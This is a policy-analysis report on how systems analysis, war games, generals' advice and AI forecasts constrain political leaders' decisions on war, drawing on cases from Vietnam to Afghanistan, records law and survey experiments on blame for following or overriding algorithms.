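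Richard Nixon promised to root out the "whiz-kid approach". From 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, gave the services a spending ceiling and let them propose their own forces within it. The analysts could only review the proposals. A few weeks before Nixon took office, Enthoven had predicted that it would be "almost suicidal" for a secretary to dispense with analysis, because his only real defence in politics was the ability to show that he understood the issues. Laird kept the analysts' office, which partly supports Enthoven's prediction. But Laird had spent 16 years in Congress and had other defences. He wanted the services' cooperation while he cut their budgets and withdrew from Vietnam, and giving them back the initiative was an easy way to get it.

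Neither McNamara nor Laird had to follow the analysis, so a superior who gains power from it can also give it up when other things matter more to him.

### Counting in Vietnam

Many people blame systems analysis for the Vietnam War because McNamara talked about the war in numbers. After his first visit, in 1962, he said every measurement showed the United States was winning. The military command later counted enemy dead, weapons captured, bombs dropped and hamlets pacified.

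These figures mostly tracked a policy officials had already chosen. No one set out the alternatives to attrition and compared them at the margin. The people counting also had an interest in the result, because commanders' careers depended on high body counts. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% said the counts were often inflated. In 1967, the White House also pressured the CIA to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces.

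Enthoven's office had little to do with running the war and no authority over operations. Its analysts pointed out that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses, a serious objection to attrition. Enthoven said later that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, didn't think he needed scientific evaluation of what worked. Enthoven had a reputation to protect, but his account fits what he said in 1968, when he listed military operations among the fields that analysis had barely touched.

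### The SIGMA war games

The government did test its Vietnam policy in political-military games. Between 1962 and 1967 the Joint Chiefs ran a series called SIGMA, in which teams played the United States, North Vietnam and other parties while a control group decided what their moves led to. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that game after game ended in a costly stalemate that bombing could not break. The team that played the enemy in 1962 said it aimed to win even if that took years, while the American side seemed to aim only to avoid losing.

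The best-documented game is SIGMA I-64, held from 6 to 9 April 1964. It had three teams of about 15 players, according to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Ford, then a CIA officer working on Vietnam estimates, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the players ranged from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals and their civilian equivalents, and that senior officials reviewed the play. A letter from Richard Helms, then a senior CIA official, shows that John McCone, the agency's director, expected to join the senior American policy team.

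The American players bombed North Vietnam, which suffered heavy damage but kept up its pressure on the South. By the end, the American side could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, angrily charged that the game had been rigged. Two CIA participants wrote to McCone that the other players had made "facile assumptions" about what bombing would achieve and had underestimated American public opinion.

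The second game of 1964, held in September, had more powerful players than the first. A Horse of Peas (2009), a history blog, lists McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, along with McCone, LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Wheeler led the North Vietnamese side, which answered American bombing by sending more troops south, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a *Los Angeles Times* report. Kempster describes the game as part of a study by Robert Johnson, a State Department official, that also predicted bombing would fail. But Ford dates that study to March, so the game and the study were probably separate exercises that reached the same conclusion.

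The games were only partly accurate as predictions. SIGMA I-64 ended without a decision, not with an American defeat, and China did not intervene as it had in Korea, which was the players' great fear. But the players were right on the main question, judging that bombing would not make Hanoi give up.

The games persuaded some of the people who took part. McCone lost confidence in bombing, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was still considering air attacks after a game had shown they wouldn't work. Bundy, LeMay and McNamara dismissed the results. McNamara had seen that a missile defence depended on how the Soviets would respond, but by Schneider and Ganz's account he thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

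Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson believed that the president had probably read his study. Either way, the planning continued. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) covers a game that ran from 26 to 30 July 1965. On 28 July, while the game was still under way, President Johnson announced that he was sending another 50,000 troops.

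Systems analysis requires comparing options, but the games tested one option and found it bad without comparing it with any other that officials were willing to consider. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could offer no other strategy that would have prevented a Communist victory. He said policymakers felt they had no alternative, because a negotiated settlement would probably have led to the same result sooner. A president who believes that every option leads to defeat may well choose the one that postpones it. And because the games were secret, the president could override them without losing support among voters or in Congress.

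### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Systems analysis left the leader to make the most political judgments. In the missile defence example, suppose that building the system is worth 10 if the Soviets don't react and −5 if they do, because the money is wasted. Building it makes sense only if the chance of a reaction is below two-thirds. Enthoven would have given the president only the two values, so a president who wanted the system could say that he thought a reaction unlikely. An AI forecaster would also estimate the chance of a reaction. If its estimate were 85%, the president would have to explain why that was more than 18 points too high.

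AI can also work through the diplomacy that the SIGMA teams played out by hand, and it can test a negotiated settlement alongside a bombing campaign. That would leave less of the decision to a president's unaided judgment, which gives presidents more reason to resist AI than Johnson had to resist Enthoven. The forecasts will go on file even though they may be less reliable than a count of destroyed factories.

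With AI, others can also develop their own analysis much faster. McNamara had a near-monopoly on systems analysis at first, and the military services took years to build staffs that could answer his. Today, every department and congressional office can have a counterpart to the president's AI system almost immediately.

In 1969 Nixon asked Congress to pay for a missile defence to protect the Minuteman silos, and experts outside government published their own estimates of how many missiles would survive a Soviet attack without it. George Rathjens of MIT estimated about a quarter. Albert Wohlstetter, who had pioneered this kind of analysis at RAND, estimated about 5%. The programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Public analysis had come much closer to binding a president than McNamara's office ever did, but because the experts disagreed, every senator could cite one who supported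 their position. AI would constrain a president more if his opponents' systems and his own mostly gave similar answers.

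## When do leaders follow or overrule military advice?

Few voters had heard of Enthoven, so a president who ignored his analysts risked little outside Washington. Rejecting military advice is riskier because most people can't check what generals say about a war, many trust them, and the leader may have to defend the decision against someone in uniform. AI analysis could become similarly expert, hard to check and awkward to reject, which makes military advice its closest precedent.

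### What a rejected general can do

A general who loses an argument with a president can resign, talk to a reporter, answer truthfully when a congressional committee asks what the advice was, or stay in the job and carry out the order slowly. *Shaping National Security Decisions* (Karlin, 2026), a review of Elizabeth Saunders's book *The Insiders' Game*, retells an example from Lebanon. After a bomb killed 241 American military personnel in Beirut in 1983, President Reagan ordered looser rules for using force in response. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, apparently failed to carry out the order, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs didn't support it either. Reagan withdrew the Marines early the next year.

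Saunders (2015) argues in *War and the Inner Circle* that the main audience for a decision about war is often a small group of legislators, senior officials and military leaders. They can hurt a leader directly by blocking bills, holding up appointments or undermining the policy. Their dissent can also alert voters, who know little about foreign policy and take their cues from people they trust. The warning is strongest when it comes from someone who would normally support the leader, such as one of the leader's own generals.

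Leaders therefore bargain with members of the group. Because the group is small, presidents can win over its most important members individually, by changing strategy or doing them a favour on an unrelated question. Presidents can also keep bad news from people who would use it against them. If the bargaining works, voters may never learn that anyone disagreed.

### How much public support is a general worth?

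Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, measured how much military leaders' views affect public support for using force. In the summer of 2012 they surveyed 5,500 Americans online about several real and hypothetical situations. They told some people that military leaders favoured using force, told others that military leaders opposed it, and told the rest nothing about the military's view. Hearing that military leaders were opposed lowered support by 7 percentage points on average, while hearing that they were in favour raised it by 3. Republicans responded most, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013).

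If half the public would support escorting ships through the blockade when the generals kept quiet, these figures imply that 53% would support it with the generals' endorsement and 43% against their advice. A president who wants to send the escorts therefore has a strong reason to get the generals' agreement first, since their opposition would lower support by 7 points. A president who wants to stay out has less to fear, because generals who publicly called for escorts would raise support for sending them by only 3 points, less than half as much.

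*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) found the same asymmetry in later experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews. The cues worked mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and to a lesser degree whether they expected it to succeed. But officers know far more than other people about a mission's chances, and have no special authority on whether the country ought to attempt it. Brookings' *Which Military Opinions To Listen To* makes the same distinction, and criticizes politicians for blurring it by substituting a general's opinion for a decision of their own.

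The experiments measure how the public responds to the cues it receives, but leaders work hard to control which cues become public. *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War* (Saunders 2018) combines a survey experiment with a study of President Obama's decisions on Afghanistan. It concludes that presidents bargain with the advisers whose support or opposition would most affect public opinion, so the most damaging dissent may never become public. A leader who seems to have lost no public support over a decision may have changed it beforehand to satisfy those advisers.

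### Four presidents and a prime minister

In the autumn of 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, had just won a victory at Inchon with a landing that the Joint Chiefs had doubted. President Truman and the Chiefs then let him advance towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war. MacArthur wanted to extend the fighting to China, but Truman refused. In April 1951 the Republican leader in the House read out a letter from MacArthur that criticised this policy, and Truman dismissed MacArthur within a week.

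About two-thirds of Americans sided with MacArthur. He addressed Congress, and senators held hearings that lasted into the summer. But the Joint Chiefs had agreed to the dismissal, and their chairman, Omar Bradley, told the senators that MacArthur's plan would lead to the wrong war with the wrong enemy. Support for MacArthur faded once other generals contradicted him. Truman's approval rating, already below 30%, fell only a few more points.

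President Kennedy deferred to his experts at first. In April 1961, three months after taking office, he approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs had given an earlier version of the plan a "fair chance" of success, and the officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant about 30%. Cancelling the landing would have left the exiles angry and ready to tell everyone that Kennedy had lost his nerve. The landing failed within three days. Kennedy took responsibility in public, and his approval rating rose above 80%. Over the next 18 months, he replaced both the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

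In October 1962 the Chiefs urged Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. General LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told him that a blockade would be almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade. By then he distrusted military assurances, and Robert McNamara and several other civilian advisers supported him. The meetings were secret, so the Chiefs couldn't appeal to the public or Congress without revealing the crisis. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and overruling the Chiefs did Kennedy almost no political harm. If the blockade had failed, LeMay's testimony about his warning would have been very damaging.

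President Obama avoided a public fight with his generals over Afghanistan but accepted a bigger war than he wanted. In September 2009 the *Washington Post* obtained a confidential assessment by General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there. McChrystal wanted about 40,000 more troops to fight the insurgency, while Vice President Biden wanted a smaller mission against terrorists. Obama sent 30,000 and announced when they would start to leave. Karlin says Obama set aside the approach he preferred because he thought the strategy needed broad support from the national security establishment. He had all his senior advisers read and endorse the strategy, and told them to object then or support it wholeheartedly.

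President Biden overruled his generals in April 2021, when he ordered the last 2,500 or so troops out of Afghanistan. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mark Milley, and the regional commander, Kenneth McKenzie, both thought some should stay, but neither resigned. Polls showed that most Americans wanted to leave, and President Trump had already agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. Then Kabul fell, and a bomb at its airport killed 13 American service members. Biden's approval rating fell sharply that summer, though COVID-19 and rising prices also contributed. In September, both generals told senators under oath that they had thought some troops should stay. Weeks earlier, Biden had said on television that he couldn't recall anyone advising him to keep 2,500 there.

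In 2010 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, reportedly told the military to prepare for an attack on Iran's nuclear sites. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad spy agency, Meir Dagan, objected. In recordings broadcast on Israeli television in 2015, Barak said that Ashkenazi had told them the military wasn't ready, and that two ministers they had counted on changed their minds the following year, though Barak had an interest in blaming others. An Israeli prime minister needs colleagues' votes for such an attack, so experts can stop it by persuading a couple of ministers, even if they don't persuade the public. Netanyahu still faced criticism. After retiring, Dagan publicly called bombing Iran the stupidest idea he had ever heard. When Netanyahu did attack Iran in June 2025, he had the military's support.

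The leaders who successfully overruled a general all had support. Truman had other generals on his side, Kennedy had most of his civilian advisers, and Biden had favorable polls and an agreement that his predecessor had signed. Netanyahu, who failed, had too few ministers behind him. The result mattered as much as the support, since Biden's critics hurt him most after Kabul fell.

Most of these cases also fit the survey's asymmetry. Truman, Kennedy in 1962 and Biden all refused generals who wanted more force, while Netanyahu wanted force and gave way to chiefs who didn't. Obama is the exception. He might easily have won majority support for a smaller war from the public, but not from his advisers. Saunders thinks elite politics gives decisions about war a hawkish bias, according to the Cato Institute. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) studied 2,881 deliberations between American presidents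 and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and found that hawkish advisers had consistently large effects on decisions. Polls may therefore be a poor guide to how much refusing the generals hurts a president inside the government.

### Written dissent in the Iran war

About twice a month, the Pentagon prepares a classified book of orders on where ships, aircraft and troops will go. American commanders who disagree with the defence secretary's order but will carry it out can now record this with a standard "non-concur". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026) describes the book of 14 August, in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended deployments for the war with Iran. The commanders for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America non-concurred, as did the Navy's top admiral, Daryl Caudle, who warned that barely a quarter of the destroyers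 were ready to deploy. Army and Air Force leaders agreed to the extension but stressed that the risk was significant.

The dissent was in the newspapers 16 days later. Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, calling non-concurs "standard" and publishing them "a crime". His first point is a reasonable defence, because one more override means little if commanders disagree in writing all the time. But a written warning can become more damaging if it starts to come true. Before the war General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the White House that the United States lacked the munitions for a long campaign, and the Council on Foreign Relations had published a similar worry. By the end of July shortages were limiting Trump's options. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump said he thought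 the problem "had been fixed" and demanded to know why Hegseth had apparently misled him. Caine's warning makes it harder for the White House to say that nobody saw the shortage coming.

### Is an AI system cheaper to overrule?

Unlike a general, an AI system can't resign, run for office or carry out an order slowly. The lack of resignations would be a small loss to a leader's critics, because American generals seldom resign in protest. When a senator asked General Milley why he hadn't resigned over Afghanistan, he answered that the country doesn't want generals choosing which orders to obey. The AI's inability to delay an order matters more, although officers who agree with the AI could still delay it and cite its analysis as justification.

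AI also lacks much of a general's moral authority. Surveys in France, Israel, Britain and the United States have found that people support a military operation more when they believe the soldiers themselves favour it, partly because they expect willing soldiers to fight better and partly because they care whether soldiers consent to the danger. The question of consent doesn't arise for a forecasting system. If military opinion sways the public mainly by making a mission seem legitimate, an AI system's warning might have only the weaker effect, on whether people expect the mission to succeed.

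AI advice is harder to override than a general's in one respect, because a president cannot bargain with the system. Obama could offer McChrystal 30,000 troops and get his support in return, but if a president adopts three-quarters of an AI system's recommendation, the original output still recommends the other quarter. Staff can change the assumptions and run the system again, but if the first output is kept, the new one only gives an investigator a second document to ask about.

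The political damage from overruling an adviser also depends on how likely the disagreement is to become public. Suppose a president would lose 7 points if a general's opposition became public, and there is a 30% chance that it will. The expected loss is 2.1 points. An AI system's opposition might lead to a loss of only 3 points, but if its output passes through several offices and has a 70% chance of leaking, the expected loss is the same. These probabilities are invented, but they show that overruling a less persuasive adviser doesn't necessarily do less damage.

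Opponents may not need a leak, because a congressional committee can give a similar model the public facts and publish its answer, much as de Waal did with Claude and the attack on Iran. That would not have helped Kennedy's critics in October 1962, because the public didn't know about the missiles in Cuba until he announced them on television. It would have been easy in 2021, when the public knew roughly how many troops were in Afghanistan and what the Taliban were doing. A president could use a different model to rebut the first, as Truman used Bradley to rebut MacArthur, but only if the models disagree.

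### What the law keeps

Whether an override leaves a record depends partly on the law. In August, the National Archives gave American agencies instructions in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Under this guidance, using a chatbot doesn't by itself create a federal record, which an agency would have to keep. A prompt or answer probably becomes a record if officials save it in an agency system and either circulate it or use it for official business. Results that nobody acts on are probably not records, and a conversation that stays only on the chatbot company's servers isn't necessarily one.

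An official who relies on an AI recommendation has therefore probably created a record, while one who reads it alone, rejects it and closes the window may leave nothing that the law requires anyone to keep. The National Archives also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. In some cases, an agency could lawfully destroy an AI-written draft that advised against the escorts once the final memorandum recommended them.

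Some rules on AI records are stricter. The U.S. Army (2025) tells the owners of its AI systems to capture the records those systems generate, including users' prompts and the output. In King County, Washington, prompts and answers about county business are public records that people can request. A county official's prompts may therefore be easier to obtain than a cabinet secretary's question about a war, which the government can classify. But Congress can subpoena a document whether or not it counts as a federal record, although the administration may fight the subpoena successfully.

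The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers records that presidents and their staff create or receive in their official duties. The act predates chatbots, but it would seem to cover a president's question to Grok about capturing a foreign leader. The public usually can't see these records until at least five years after the president's term ends, which is too late to affect the next election.

On 1 April 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department issued an opinion calling the Presidential Records Act "invalid in its entirety", according to a lawsuit by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) and another group. Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that Judge John Bates ruled in May that the White House must keep obeying the Act. American Oversight, which brought one of the cases, says in *Trump and the Presidential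 Records Act* (2026) that his order covers the National Security Council and all the president's advisers. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes an appeal hearing at which the judges pressed the government's lawyer on what limits a president's power over his papers. If the administration wins, a president could consult AI, override it and legally destroy the evidence, though copies might still exist on a company's servers or with an aide.

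### Generals who use AI themselves

AI may also influence the advice that generals give leaders. A 2026 proposal would use it to improve commanders' intuition when they advise on whether to go to war. In interviews published in 2022, 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers told the researcher Sjøgren that commanders rely heavily on intuition. Experts develop good intuition through long practice in settings where they can fail safely and learn why a plan worked. Exercises give officers some of this practice, but few officers advise on more than one or two decisions to go to war.

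Under the proposal, a system would combine data on terrain, weather and forces to rank possible courses of action, and produce diagrams of the situation for commanders. Wearable devices could warn them when they were too tired to think clearly. Commanders would still choose what to recommend. The proposal doesn't endorse deployment, and it acknowledges that commanders might come to trust the system too much or lose skills they no longer practised.

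The ranking would matter most to a leader because it could remove options before the leader sees them. A 2023 US Army handbook already says commanders can save time by developing fewer courses of action, and only one if time is very short. During the Afghanistan review, Obama complained that the Pentagon had in effect given him a single option, but he could at least question McChrystal about it. If a general's staff had used AI to discard the alternatives, the general might not know why they were discarded, but could still testify if the president rejected the remaining option.

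## Do voters punish a leader who follows a machine?

A president who sends the escorts on an AI system's recommendation might lose votes just for listening to a machine. Or the recommendation might shield the president from blame if the convoy comes under fire. Scholars have argued for both effects, which would give leaders opposite incentives.

### Abdication and cover

The argument that deference costs votes is about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that someone has the right to decide. It goes as follows:

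1. Voters give power to a particular person.
2. They expect that person to use their own judgment and to answer for it at the next election.
3. A leader who visibly adopts a machine's conclusion seems to have abandoned that duty.
4. Leaders want to stay in office, so they will avoid deferring.

The critics who told Kristersson that Swedes had not elected ChatGPT relied on the first two steps. The third is a claim about how people react, so experiments can test it. The fourth doesn't quite follow, because a leader who fears looking deferential can hide the deference instead of giving it up.

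One argument is that deference saves votes by deflecting some of the blame for a disaster. A leader who followed the system can point to its recommendation, but one who overrode it is on record as having ignored a precise warning. A leader who is unsure and mostly wants to avoid blame will therefore follow the system. The legal scholar Harry Surden made this argument about judges who use software that scores how dangerous a defendant is. A judge who releases someone with a high score can expect a backlash if that person then commits a crime, so it is safer to adopt the score.

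*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that an algorithm's lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. They may also have found the recommendation informative, since they have little else to go on in borderline cases.

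The two arguments' predictions differ most clearly for a leader who followed an AI recommendation that led to disaster. If voters care mainly about legitimacy, they should blame this leader more than one who made the same mistake unaided, but if the recommendation provides political cover, they should blame the leader less.

### A judge, a drunk driver and an algorithm

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this with a story close to Surden's. In 2021, two samples of Americans (923 and 1,842 people) read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge grants probation, and the driver later causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge agreed with,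 or prison, which the judge overruled. Participants then rated how much the judge was to blame, from 1 to 10.

A judge who had agreed with the algorithm received more blame than one who had decided alone, by roughly 0.8 of a point on the ten-point scale. A judge who had overruled it also received more blame, by roughly 0.5 of a point. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer. Participants blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. They were also about equally willing to vote for the judge in every version.

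The size of these effects matters to a leader who wants to avoid blame. Suppose Surden is right, and that on a scale from 0 to 1 voters assign 0.3 to a leader who follows an AI system into a disaster and 0.9 to one who overrides it into a disaster. A leader who minimised expected blame would follow the system even when following seemed almost three times as likely to end badly. Now suppose that a leader who decides alone gets 0.6, and add the increases from the experiment. The blame for a disaster is then 0.69 after following the system and 0.66 after overriding it, so the same leader would follow only if following was at least 4% less likely to end badly. A leader who didn't care about blame would make nearly the same choice.

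In March 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 new participants, using only the versions with the algorithm and the one where the judge decides alone. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and no longer statistically significant. Apart from the advice, the versions also differed slightly in wording, which might account for effects this small. The algorithm's advice seems to have had little effect on blame in either direction.

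When the judge overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted experts least. But most participants didn't trust experts enough to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm than for deciding without one.

The second study also found some support for the abdication argument. Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and those who said so assigned more blame. Some wrote comments such as "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this reaction explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, though they warn that this kind of estimate is fragile. The extra blame was also very small, at less than 2% of the scale.

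Participants were never told that the judge would have decided differently without the algorithm. By this report's definitions, the judge may only have agreed with it, but some participants treated that agreement as deference. A president who had already wanted to send the escorts could also be suspected of deference after mentioning that the AI had recommended them.

Leaders may be able to shift slightly less blame to an AI than to an aide. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had acted selfishly or generously after receiving advice. When those people had followed the advice, participants shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but the difference was tiny, explaining less than 0.5% of the variation in the ratings.

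### From a judge to a president

The complaint about abdication probably applies more strongly to a president than to a judge, because sentencing law limits what a judge can do, while a president deciding whether to risk war over an ally's port has very wide discretion. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Eri Bertsou, which found that people want experts to help decide how to carry out a policy, but not which policy to adopt. Similarly, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, report that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI handling routine administration, but less so when a decision was complex or discretionary.

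The blame argument could also be stronger for a president than the experiment suggests. Participants read one short story, and nobody told them what to make of it. A president has opponents who can repeat an ignored warning for months. In the 1988 presidential election, supporters of George H. W. Bush ran advertisements attacking Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over Willie Horton, who had committed a rape after failing to return from weekend leave from a state prison. People who read about a similar case in a survey might hardly change their votes. Generals' opposition also moves the public more than their endorsement does. If an AI system's warnings work the same way, overriding one would be riskier than following it.

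The judge in the story could only be shown to have been too lenient, because nobody can find out whether a defendant in prison would have reoffended. A president can also be shown to have been too lenient, for example by ignoring a recommendation to escort ships that the hostile navy then sinks. But people can sometimes also see that a president was too aggressive, as they did when the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction. A president who had attacked on an AI system's advice would then want to cite that advice, and the experiment didn't cover that kind of mistake.

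Voters also already have opinions about a president, whereas they knew nothing about this judge. A president's supporters will often excuse a decision that went badly. The finding about trust in experts suggests that some presidents could override AI with less political damage than others. If most of a president's voters distrust experts, they may see an override as a sign of independence. Party does not reliably predict this, however, since people who identified more strongly as Republicans blamed the judge more both for following the algorithm and for overruling it.

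Attitudes may also have changed since 2022, when few participants had ever used a chatbot. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May survey that asked 1,000 people about campaigns that use AI to write websites, advertisements and scripts for canvassers. About 45% said this would make them less likely to support the candidate, 44% said it would make no difference, and 11% said it would make them more likely. However, the question was about campaign material, and people often predict their own votes badly. Ozer and colleagues ran a better test, comparing the answers of people who had read different stories, and found no effect on voting.

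These differences make the experiment a weak guide to how much voters would punish a president. Its main result still counts against the simplest version of the blame argument, because even a well-credentialed algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Leaders may believe it would protect them anyway. If the Kentucky judges followed recommendations to avoid blame, they were acting on how they expected the public to react, and a president with the same mistaken expectation would defer just as readily. The president may also worry less about voters than about a congressional committee, whose members have time to read the file and a reason to quote from it.

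### When the decision is to kill

People seem to shift some of the blame to machines that act on their own. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy a military system had, and asked participants how much they blamed a drone operator after a mistake killed civilians. Participants blamed the operator less when the system was more autonomous. Their confidence in the system's reliability hardly changed, although a more personal kind of trust declined.

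Using AI somewhat reduced the blame on the drone operator but not on the judge, probably because the judge only consulted the AI and kept the decision, while the operator had partly lost it to the weapon. But someone more senior than the operator chooses how autonomous a weapon is, and if people hold that person responsible, the blame could move up towards the president. A president who hoped to avoid blame by delegating would also have to hand over control openly, which is the use of AI that people like least.

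*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a poll of 1,976 American adults that Morning Consult ran for ITIF on 25 February. In the poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy weapons controlled by AI, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them.

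These opinions may be less firm than they look. The poll took place during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the military use of the company's AI, and 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Agreeing that a human should decide is also easy when the question mentions no disadvantage, such as a slower response to an incoming missile.

In a larger survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) questioned 9,000 people in January, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany, Finland and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. They rated analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and disrupting enemy communications higher than the three lethal uses. Among the lethal uses, they rated identifying possible targets for air strikes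 highest, followed by suggesting ways to attack during a battle. In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

Even this system scored above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except Britain, where it averaged 3.89. These scores don't necessarily contradict the American poll, because people can find a defensive weapon fairly acceptable when they consider it alone and still say that a human should always have the final decision.

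The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society, followed by hawkish views. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was clearly related to opposition to the fully autonomous weapon, but barely related to opinions about the six uses taken together. So a leader whose armed forces use AI to find targets probably doesn't face broad opposition on principle. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think AI is dangerous but expect other countries to use it anyway.

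None of these uses involves a head of government deciding whether to go to war. The closest, suggesting attacks during a battle, applies only once a war has begun. If people become more reluctant as more lives depend on the decision, they should be even more reluctant to let a machine choose between war and peace, but the survey had no question about that.

Opinion about autonomous weapons also depends on how well people think they work. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in all four countries, but the type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. If support depends on perceived risk, it could grow as the systems improve.

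### Would people rather have the machine?

Some surveys suggest that voters might welcome a leader who deferred to AI. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported on a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, taken before most people had used a chatbot. A quarter of them preferred that AI make policy decisions instead of politicians.

More recently, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that surveys people in about 70 countries, reported in *How the World Lives with AI* that 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025, according to the organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

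The organisation also says that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) instead describes the result as 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. If that description is right, the figures come from two separate questions and show only that at least 30% trust their chatbot but not their officials. An earlier article, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, put the chatbot figure at 50% across three rounds.

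More importantly, these questions are about a chatbot that works for the person answering, while a president's AI system works for the president. Someone who trusts their own chatbot more than politicians might not think better of a politician who obeys one, and might ask, as Lee Jun-seok did in South Korea, why the country still needs a president. Young people's enthusiasm also has limits. The Washington Times (2025) ran a headline that 41% of young voters would hand government decisions to AI, but at least six in ten opposed letting an advanced AI take over decisions on policy, the military or human rights.

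People seem to trust AI more for facts than for judgment. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American citizens, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. Americans may even trust AI more than their government for information. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* cites a November 2025 poll in which 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 31% for the American government. A president might therefore gain a little support by citing AI on whether the blockading ships are likely to shoot, but lose support by citing it on whether the port is worth the risk.

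Studies usually find a clear difference between how people judge AI that helps politicians and how they judge AI that replaces them. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment in which 572 people judged decisions made by European Union politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. The researchers measured three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say (input), whether the process is fair and open (throughput), and whether the results are good (output). Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and the results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

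Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, found the same preference for help over replacement in November 2024, but also less enthusiasm for help. They asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan how far they supported two uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5:

| Use of AI | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
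| AI or robots deciding instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents completely rejected replacing politicians with AI, and almost half completely rejected even letting AI help them. British graduates were more favourable than other respondents to AI that helped politicians. But among people with similar general attitudes to AI, graduates were less favourable to AI that replaced politicians. People who trusted the government were more willing to let politicians use AI's help, so a leader who is already unpopular may have the most to lose by admitting to using it.

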